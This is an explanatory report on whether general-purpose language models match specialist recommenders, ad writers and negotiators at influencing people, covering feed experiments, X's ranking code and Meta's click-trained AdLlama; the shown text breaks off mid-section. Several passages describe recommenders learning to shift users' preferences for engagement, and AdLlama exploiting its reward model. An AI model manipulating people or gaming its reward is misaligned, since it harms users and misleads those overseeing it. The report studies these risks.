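# Do general-purpose AI models match specialist systems at influencing people?

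## What makes an influence system general-purpose or specialist?

Some AI systems are built specifically to influence what people believe, buy or agree to. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform, usually ranks items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Advertising systems are designed to show people advertisements they will click, and automated negotiators are designed to get a good price. Companies train large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write code, summarise documents and answer questions, but the same models can also argue a case or haggle.

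*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by its breadth, in contrast to systems "specialised for one specific function or domain". A general-purpose model is therefore a large language model trained for a wide range of tasks and not specifically to influence people. A specialist influence system is trained or designed to maximise one measured form of influence, such as clicks, time spent, attitude change or deal value. A hybrid is a general-purpose model with further training or selection on an influence signal, such as sales or shifts in opinion.

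It is hard to say whether general-purpose models match specialist systems, because chatbots hold conversations while feed rankers order content, and researchers rarely give both the same task. Researchers mostly test chatbots in survey experiments, while platforms test rankers on their own users, and outsiders seldom see the results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it is difficult to study a recommender in use without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give when the findings could hurt their reputation. Bengio and colleagues also list the role of AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, among the gaps in the evidence on manipulation.

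### Persuasion, manipulation and negotiation

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this broad definition and treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons that the person can inspect. Negotiation is an exchange of offers between parties who want different terms but may both gain from a deal. A negotiator can do well by changing the other party's mind only about the price.

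Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues sort the competing definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it pursues that incentive systematically (which they call intent), whether people are unaware of the attempt, and whether it harms them. A strength of this scheme is that it also covers systems that produce no text. For example, a recommender might steer viewers into a long video series because people who have already spent hours on something are reluctant to stop. It would have an incentive to change viewers' behavior, and few of them would notice.

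### Five ways in which the systems differ

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up. For a feed ranker this is mostly predicted engagement, though rarely engagement alone. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray give a simplified scoring formula, which *Recommended Selves* (2026) reproduces:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected dwell time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

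P is a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers on the post. Suppose two posts differ only in the first three terms. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance each of a comment and a share, for a total of 0.23. The second has a 5% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a comment and a 2% chance of a share, for a total of 0.40. The ranker puts the second post higher, even though it is less likely to get a like. An ordinary chatbot's training includes no equivalent calculation.

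Systems also differ in their feedback signal, the information they get after acting. A ranker gets a new signal each time someone scrolls past a post. These signals are plentiful but crude. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they disproportionately reflect quick, emotional reactions. Opinion change is much harder to observe. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had to ask people how far they agreed with a political statement before and after each conversation. The signal's time span also matters. A recommender cannot make someone dependent with one video, as Carroll and colleagues note, but a capable system that optimises over many steps could do so gradually.

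Influence systems also differ in the data they have about individuals. Recommenders draw on each user's past behaviour, stated preferences and current context. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes rankers that combine dozens or hundreds of such signals. A chatbot talking to a new user has only what that user types. Experimenters can add personalisation, which means adapting a message to data about its recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also nine demographic and political facts.

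Influence systems can act by ranking, writing, conversing or bidding, and few can do all four. A ranking system picks from what other people have posted. A system that writes advertisements cannot answer an objection. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes bargaining programs that can only make, accept or reject offers.

Some systems also control who they reach. A feed ranker affects everyone who opens the app, and an advertising platform selects its audience. A chatbot usually reaches only people who start a conversation or are paid by a researcher to have one.

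### How training adds an influence signal

A language model's training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal weights to predict what comes next. For example, it learns to give "book" a high probability after the words "spend your weekend with a new". Post-training is any training that follows. One common form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

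Suppose a bookshop wants an advertisement that people will click. Developers can collect pairs of past advertisements with the same picture and the same target audience but different wording, and note which version drew more clicks. From many such pairs they train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well an output will score on the chosen outcome. The language model then drafts new lines for the bookshop, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards the kind of line that scores well. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe this recipe. The quantity they maximise is, in words:

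predicted performance − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × length

β and α set the size of the two penalties. The distance penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well, and the length penalty counters its tendency to write advertisements that are too long.

The same method can use signals other than clicks. A reward model trained on survey answers predicts belief change. When the signal is raters' preferences between two answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful. Ordinary chatbots have therefore usually had some training on human approval, so general-purpose models and hybrids are less distinct than their definitions imply.

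### The range from chatbot to ranker

The most general-purpose system is an unmodified chatbot, used as its developer released it and with no instruction to influence anyone. A prompted chatbot has the same weights plus an instruction, which may be as short as "Be as persuasive as you can", one of the prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Prompting is a form of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their "base" models no training in persuasion but did prompt them to persuade. Results for "unmodified" models in experiments of this kind therefore come from prompted models, and provide little evidence of how a chatbot behaves when nobody has asked it to persuade.

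Best-of-k selection comes next. The chatbot generates k candidate replies, and the system sends the one the reward model scores highest. Hackenburg and colleagues used at least 12 candidates per turn in one study and 20 in another. The chatbot's weights stay the same, so the method also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. Fine-tuning changes the weights, either by training the model to imitate successful conversations or through reinforcement learning, which Facebook used for its advertisement writer.

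Language models joined to a planner are more specialized. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, pairs a language model that writes messages with a strategic model. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) notes that the original work left it unclear which part accounted for Cicero's success. The same problem can arise with any system of this type.

Rankers and bidding algorithms that use no language at all are at the specialist end. The freight-price negotiators of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues include hand-written rules, search programs, optimisers and learned policies, all of which exchange numbers. A system that doesn't use language can still use language-model technology. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the social network X ranks posts with a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, based on xAI's Grok. That ranker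 is still a specialist influence system because its objective is to predict engagement, which it does from a user's likes, replies and shares, and the category depends on a system's objective rather than its architecture.

Real products often combine several of these. A language model may write five versions of an advertisement, and then a delivery system that doesn't use language shows people the versions that perform best.

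### What the tests measure

Studies of opinion change usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average agreement between people whom a system tried to persuade and a control group, in percentage points on a 0–100 scale. If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points. The result depends heavily on what the control group receives. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In those of Akbulut and colleagues, it received information cards that already leaned towards one side, which makes a large effect harder to achieve, so equal figures from the two designs would not mean equal persuasiveness. Some researchers also record how a model tries to persuade, for example by measuring claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation.

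Advertisers use the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement was shown, so 12 clicks in 1,000 showings is a rate of 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. It also doesn't show what people would have done without the advertisement. To account for this, *Close Enough?* (2022) uses lift, which is the extra purchases or other conversions that advertising causes, as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway. If 1.2% of viewers buy and 1.0% would have bought regardless, the lift is 20%.

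In bargaining, surplus share is the part of the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's limit that one party captures. If a buyer will pay at most $1,000, a seller will accept no less than $800, and they settle on $850, the seller captures a quarter of the surplus. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues instead score prices from an agent's worst acceptable deal (0) to its ambitious target (1). If the seller's target was $900, the same deal scores 0.5. Both figures are correct, but they can't be compared directly because they use different scales.

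Time spent, a standard measure for feeds, is easy to record but hard to interpret. For example, Stray and colleagues point out that older users who read more slowly would look more satisfied than they are, because they spend longer on each item.

There is no conversion rate between these measures. Clicks don't measure belief, because people click on things that annoy them and change their minds without clicking on anything. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted nine minutes on average, whereas a feed influences people a little at a time over months. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of days would not make the two comparable, because effects can fade and people who have already shifted have less room to shift further. Effect per person also leaves out reach. A hypothetical shift of a tenth of a point among 100 million users could matter more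 in an election than a shift of 8 points among 1,000 volunteers, though it is far smaller per person.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Many studies compare a model with people. The result depends heavily on which people, since an untrained or bored opponent makes any model look strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, therefore used several kinds of human opponent, including laypeople, tournament winners, canvassers and debaters. Such comparisons can show whether a model could outdo a human campaigner, but not whether it could outdo a recommender system.

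Another design compares the same model before and after specialisation. The 2025 *Levers* experiments gave two sizes of Meta's open Llama model the same general training in conversation, then compared four versions of each: one with no persuasion training, one trained to imitate persuasive dialogues, one with a reward model choosing its replies, and one combining both methods. Because the four versions share a starting model, differences between them can be attributed to the specialisation. The experiments do not show how a system built for influence from the start would have performed.

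Comparing a general-purpose model with a specialist system addresses the main question directly, but it is the rarest of the three comparisons. The other two can't replace it. If a chatbot is more persuasive than canvassers, and a ranking algorithm keeps people scrolling longer than a chronological feed does, we still don't know whether the chatbot or the ranking algorithm influences people more.

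Two recent studies come close to a direct comparison. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. Everyone faced the same choice, but the search page only moved sponsored books towards the top, which is much weaker than a ranker trained on each shopper's history. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues put language models into the same freight market as real specialist negotiating systems, and say that no earlier evaluation had brought all these families of systems together under one protocol. However, both sides of each negotiation were software, so the tournament measures skill at bargaining with other programs and doesn't test influence over people.

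## How much do engagement-ranked feeds change opinions and behaviour?

Ranking a feed by predicted engagement reliably keeps people on a platform for longer, but its effect on their opinions is less certain. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, while a later one on X found a modest shift towards conservative positions among people who switched to the ranked feed. A ranker can change opinions as a side effect of choosing what people see, even if nobody programmed it to.

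### How a recommender builds a feed

X is a useful example because it publishes much of its ranking code. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to repeat the release every four weeks, as PPC Land reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, traces what happens when someone opens the app. In outline, the process runs as follows:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a retrieval model picks them because they look promising for this user.
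2. A ranking model predicts about sixty responses to each post. These include the chance that the user will like it, reply, open a link, watch the video or report it, and the number of seconds the user will spend on it.
3. The system combines these predictions in a weighted sum, then adjusts the total. For instance, a post from a stranger keeps 75% of its score, and an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%.
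4. The 50 highest-scoring posts go through final checks, and 35 reach the user.
5. The user's reactions become data for training later versions of the model.

The weights matter a great deal. In the August 2026 code, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 5. By early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who follows the releases. Suppose the ranker has to order a holiday photo, which the user will probably like or ignore, and a provocative question, which the user is more likely to answer. If the reply weight stays at 5 and nothing else differs, the change in the like weight is enough to make the two posts swap places:

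| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with like weight 0.5 | Score with like weight 0.708 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.192 |
| Provocative question | 4% | 3% | 0.170 | 0.178 |

These weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of what other people have done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. Some people had wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes because a report had a weight of −234.

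The last step creates a feedback loop. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that the ranking models learn from records of users' past engagement. If someone replies to a few angry posts, the model will predict more replies to similar posts and rank them higher, which gives that person more chances to reply. Narayanan also notes that a platform cannot release the trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders cannot work out a feed's effects from the code and have to run experiments instead.

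### Effects on engagement

Meta and outside academics collaborated on the largest experiments, which took place around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some users a chronological feed, newest posts first, for three months while others kept the default ranking. The experiment had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton University (2023).

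People who lost the ranked feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that some users made up for the difference by spending more time on TikTok and YouTube.

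X's ranking also increases engagement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished it. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people typically differ from one another. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, against 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

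Higher engagement does not mean that people prefer what they see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. They wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). One possible reason is that X users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than with content they found more palatable, as Stanford University (2026) reports. The ranker then treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that self-described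 Democrats saw more of this material, for reasons that are still unclear.

Platforms may be able to reduce how much hostile content people see without driving them away. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared a chronological feed, an imitation of commercial engagement ranking, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The last feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before.

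### Effects on attitudes

The 2020 experiments considerably changed what people saw. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43% and increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, though each had made up only about 3% of the feed. Guess and colleagues still found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarization or affective polarization (hostility towards the other party).

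Two companion experiments had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This more than halved the proportion of political news and left participants knowing less about current events, but their political attitudes did not change. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. More than 23,000 people took part, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Iyer reports that none of eight attitude measures changed detectably.

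Meta helped shape the questions and methods of these studies. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said this affected the researchers' independence, but also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. A simpler explanation for the null results is that politics made up only 13.5% of the average participant's Facebook feed and 5.3% on Instagram.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another. The Facebook and Instagram experiment only switched ranking off. On X, about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also measure what happened when they switched ranking on. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

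- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Turning ranking on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Turning it off had no comparable effect, which matches the Meta result. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

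The accounts that people follow may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to it followed at least one account that the researchers classed as conservative, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the accounts people chose to follow under ranking still affect what they see after they turn it off. Most participants in the 2020 experiments had presumably spent years with ranked feeds, and three months without one would not have undone the effect on which accounts they followed.

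This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who actively choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and the experiment included only about 1,200 of them. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and Independents. The experiment tested X's whole algorithm as it stood in 2023, so it cannot show whether the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement or from some other choice by the company.

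Another experiment on X changed only users' exposure to posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and inserted more of them for others, for a week. Control groups saw no such change.

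Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with roughly three years of change in American polarization, but the estimates are imprecise, and the 2.1-degree increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the effect did not show up in the survey at the end. The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The scale looks like the one used to measure how much a chatbot conversation persuades people, but it measures warmth towards a group rather than agreement with a claim.

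This experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that engagement ranking has this effect, because the researchers chose which posts to move. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues provides some evidence on engagement ranking itself. Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that were more hostile towards the other side than those in the chronological feed (by 0.24 standard deviations), and readers felt worse about that side immediately after reading them (by 0.17 standard deviations). But seven weeks of X's ranked feed did not measurably increase affective polarization. One possible reason is that ranking changes many things at once. For instance, it also showed people more entertainment, which could have weakened the effect of the hostile posts.

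### What short experiments could miss

Critics of these studies object that a few weeks or months may be too short to detect changes that build up over years. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, accept that this might explain the null results. They also suggest that the platforms had already existed too long for a brief change to matter, or that people get their information from many other places.

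A related objection is that the experiments changed only the participants' feeds. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts from friends whose feeds are ranked. Milli and colleagues point out that politicians, journalists and ordinary users also learn what gets attention and write more of it. Those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. If ranking has made everyone's posts angrier, comparing the two feeds won't capture that part of the effect, because both groups are reading the angrier posts.

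The X experiment found changes in attitudes within seven weeks, so short studies can detect an effect when they start with people who are not already using the ranked feed. Effects could also shrink over time. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to tweets people had just read, and acknowledge that the reactions may not last.

Experiments that remove the platform altogether are a stronger test, because they also remove the accounts people follow. Their results are mixed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another study, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, covered the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In both studies, participants who left still lived among people who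 used the platforms.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the null results as proof that feeds are harmless, but it is not evidence of a large hidden effect. To test it directly, researchers would need the platforms' cooperation to change the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly talk to one another, and compare those communities with similar ones over a long period.

### Could a recommender learn to change what people want?

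So far, changes in opinion have been a by-product of ranking. But some people are easier to keep engaged than others, so some researchers worry that a recommender could learn to change users' opinions in ways that make them easier to keep engaged.

Suppose a user clicks on 10% of cooking videos and 5% of conspiracy videos, and the system will recommend 100 videos. A recommender that maximises the chance of the next click will always show cooking, for an expected 10 clicks. But suppose that after 20 conspiracy videos the user develops a taste for them and starts clicking on 30%. A recommender that maximises total clicks would do better to show conspiracy videos from the start. It would expect 1 click from the first 20 and 24 from the other 80, for a total of 25. It could find this strategy by trial and error on enough users, without any concept of persuasion, provided that the reward covers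 the whole period.

Most rankers predict immediate responses, but they may still learn to change users in ways that raise later engagement. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used simple simulated environments in which a learner could improve its later results by changing the inputs it would receive. Each learner was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward, but learners sometimes changed their inputs when an added outer training process kept the versions with the best results over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on the long-term engagement of simulated users, which gave the systems an incentive to shift users' preferences. Penalising unwanted shifts avoided the manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

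No one has publicly shown that a deployed recommender has learned to change users' tastes to increase later engagement. Researchers would have to show both that tastes changed and that the system favoured certain posts because of their effect on later engagement. The X experiment comes closest, since the ranked feed changed whom people followed, but a system that only predicted the next like or reply could have had the same effect by accident. That explanation is consistent with X's published formula, which scores each post on predicted responses to that post.

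Still, the formula is only part of the system. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test versions of their ranking algorithms on users and look for those that keep people coming back. This resembles the outer process in the simulations. If one version happened to make users' tastes easier to satisfy, the platform might adopt it without knowing why it performed better.

### Language models inside recommenders

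Recommenders and language models increasingly share technology. X's ranker, for example, is based on Grok. In *X algorithm*, a description of the code, xAI says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" (signals defined by engineers) and that the model now learns what is relevant from each user's engagement history. The code does not show whether this ranker influences people more than its predecessor did.

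X also uses Grok to assess the content of posts. According to Mick, Grok labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. Under X's documented rules, a post with such a label gets no credit for the replies the ranker predicts. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was active, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

The reranking experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is the clearest test of a language model inside a conventional recommender. X's system first chose the posts. A language model then scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension moved posts that showed at least four of them within the feed. Reranking posts by these scores changed how people felt about their political opponents, even though the model wrote nothing and did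 not talk to anyone.

None of these tests randomly assigned people to either a feed ordered by a general-purpose model or one ordered by an engagement ranker, so they cannot show which has more influence. They do show how the two can work together. An engagement ranker needs large amounts of behavioural data to learn what people respond to, and it has no setting for political hostility. A language model can find politically hostile posts from a written description. Both halves of the experiment used the same classifier, so the direction of the effect depended only on how the operator used its scores.

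## What do targeting and click feedback add to advertising?

Training a language model on click data gets advertisers somewhat more clicks. Matching messages to individuals helps less consistently, and seems to work better when the advertiser knows how similar people responded to earlier messages. There is little field evidence on how well a general-purpose model would do without either advantage.

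An advertiser has to decide who will see an advertisement, write several versions of the text, and choose which version each person sees. Platforms now automate all three jobs, often in one system, so it can be hard to tell which of them produced a result. For example, the search-advertising system in *Interactor* (2026) generates titles and descriptions, and a ranker then picks a combination of title, description and image for each user. A single advertisement can have thousands of possible combinations.

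### Training a model to write for clicks

The most detailed public record is for AdLlama, a model that Jiang and colleagues built at Meta to write Facebook advertisements. An advertiser enters text, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them and run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which it had trained to imitate advertisements rewritten under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A larger language model wrote the first examples, and human contractors later added more. AdLlama starts from the model trained on the expanded set and adds reinforcement learning on clicks.

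The click data came from an older feature that let advertisers upload several handwritten texts for the same advertisement. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts with at least 2,000 showings each and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in wording. Their reward model gives each text a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A gets more clicks per showing than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

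If A scores 0.5 higher than B, the formula gives A a 62% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. The researchers also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it ranked similar texts less accurately.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model could get every pair right, because some texts won by chance. If two texts have the same true click rate of 3% and are each shown 2,000 times, their measured rates will often differ by half a percentage point.

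Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score minus two penalties. One discourages strange text by penalizing distance from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to possible texts. The other discourages overlong text by penalizing length, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

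In an invented example, the penalty weights are β = 0.1 on divergence and α = 0.002 on length. One version of the model writes texts that score 1.2 on average, with a divergence of 2 and a length of 60 tokens, so its total after penalties is 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.88. Another version scores 1.5, but with a divergence of 5 and a length of 150 tokens, so its total is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.70. Training would favour the first version despite its lower score before penalties.

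The penalties only partly solved the problem. After enough training, the reward score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, because the model was producing text that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Jiang and colleagues therefore monitored training with a second reward model, built from different data, and had people compare a small number of outputs before choosing which version to release.

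### How much AdLlama helped

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave about half of 34,849 US advertisers AdLlama and the other half the imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two models were equally good). At a base rate of 3.0%, a million showings produce 30,000 clicks, and a 6.7% increase would add about 2,000, or roughly one extra click per 500 showings.

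This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is compatible with any increase from about 1% to 13%. It is also adjusted for differences between advertisers, such as their past click-through rates. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, up from 16.8), but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that advertisers were more willing to use the text it proposed. But the additional variations also gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from better selection rather than better writing. However, the results include advertisements made without using the tool's suggestions, so they could understate how much AdLlama's own text helped.

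The test provides little evidence about whether a specialist writer beats a general-purpose one. Both groups used versions of the same small Llama model, and neither group received a stronger general-purpose model instructed to write engaging advertisements. Such a model might have matched AdLlama without any click data. The test also measured only clicks, not purchases or beliefs. Meta was testing its own product, and all the authors are current or former Meta employees.

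*RELATE* (2026) describes a reward that combines the quality and diversity of the text with its conversion rate, the share of showings or clicks that lead to a purchase or similar action. In a test of *Interactor* with more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million showings, descriptions from a model trained with reinforcement learning increased advertising revenue by 0.74% compared with the previous production system. The gain was modest, but the company has used the new system for most of its traffic since late May 2026.

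### Choosing among existing messages

A system can also use feedback to choose images rather than write text. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a language model that can process images and picks the most promising ones for an advertisement. In month-long tests on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the model increased click-through rates by 2.4% without the platform's own ranker and by 1.32% with it. The gain was probably smaller with the ranker because the ranker already detected some of the same differences.

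Language models can write any number of advertisements at almost no cost, but an advertiser can test only a few on real users. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing to evaluation. It recommends using past experiments to guide what the model writes and to choose a shortlist for a live test, instead of relying on a prediction model to pick the best one. The live test is needed because a predictor like AdLlama's reward model, which is right 57% of the time, can raise average performance over millions of advertisements but is a poor guide to which of two particular advertisements will do better.

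Political campaigns can get similar feedback from surveys. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that Democratic and left-leaning US campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. In the 2020 races below presidential level, the average advertisement shifted people's stated vote by 1.2 percentage points immediately after seeing it. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average would shift the stated vote by 1.7 points, about 40% more than the average advertisement.

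Hewitt and colleagues found that popular theories, such as the idea that negative advertisements work better, did little to predict which advertisements would persuade. Features that helped in 2018 often failed to help in 2020. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on experiments. However, they expect the advertisements to have much smaller effects outside a survey.

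### Matching advertisements to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advertisements work better when they suit the viewer's personality. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes, the pages and interests they had endorsed, but not by personality traits. The researchers therefore used a database that linked Likes to personality test results. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted. The researchers made some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, all for a beauty retailer, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

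The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. There were 151 purchases per million people reached when the advertisement matched the person's personality and 98 per million when it did not, an odds ratio of 1.54. Matching made no difference to clicks, so a system that learned only from clicks would have received no signal favoring matched advertisements.

Two further experiments did find an effect on clicks. One matched advertisements for a crossword app to people's openness to new experiences. The other promoted a puzzle game to an audience more introverted than average, and a text that began "Phew! Hard day?" got about 1.3 times the click-through rate of the company's usual "Ready? FIRE!"

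The main objection to these results is that different kinds of users may have seen each advertisement. The blog post *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms choose who sees an advertisement based on its content. Suppose Facebook predicts that frequent shoppers will respond to the extraverted advertisement and shows it mostly to them. That advertisement will then lead to more purchases even if its wording has no effect on anyone.

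The crossword experiment is open to this objection. Among people with low openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 users and the mismatched one only 8,926. This group accounted for most of the effect on installations. Among people with high openness, the two advertisements reached similar numbers, and matching made no significant difference to installations. Facebook may have shown the two advertisements to different kinds of people, though the uneven numbers don't prove it. Random assignment would have ruled this out. Matz and colleagues controlled for age and gender, but Facebook has much more information about its users that could affect who sees each advertisement.

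AdLlama's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it randomly assigned advertisers to models, but its reward model may have learned partly from differences in who saw each text. Some newer field studies look at delivery directly. For example, *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (Amieur, Roussillon and Goga) ran personalised advertisements by three general-purpose models on Meta's platforms and examined how the delivery algorithm treated them and how users responded.

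### Targeting voters

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because researchers randomly assign who sees what. For *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues first tested video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They used the responses to train a model that predicts which advertisement will work best on each kind of person. More than 5,000 new participants then saw an advertisement chosen at random, the one that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them. A control group saw only basic information.

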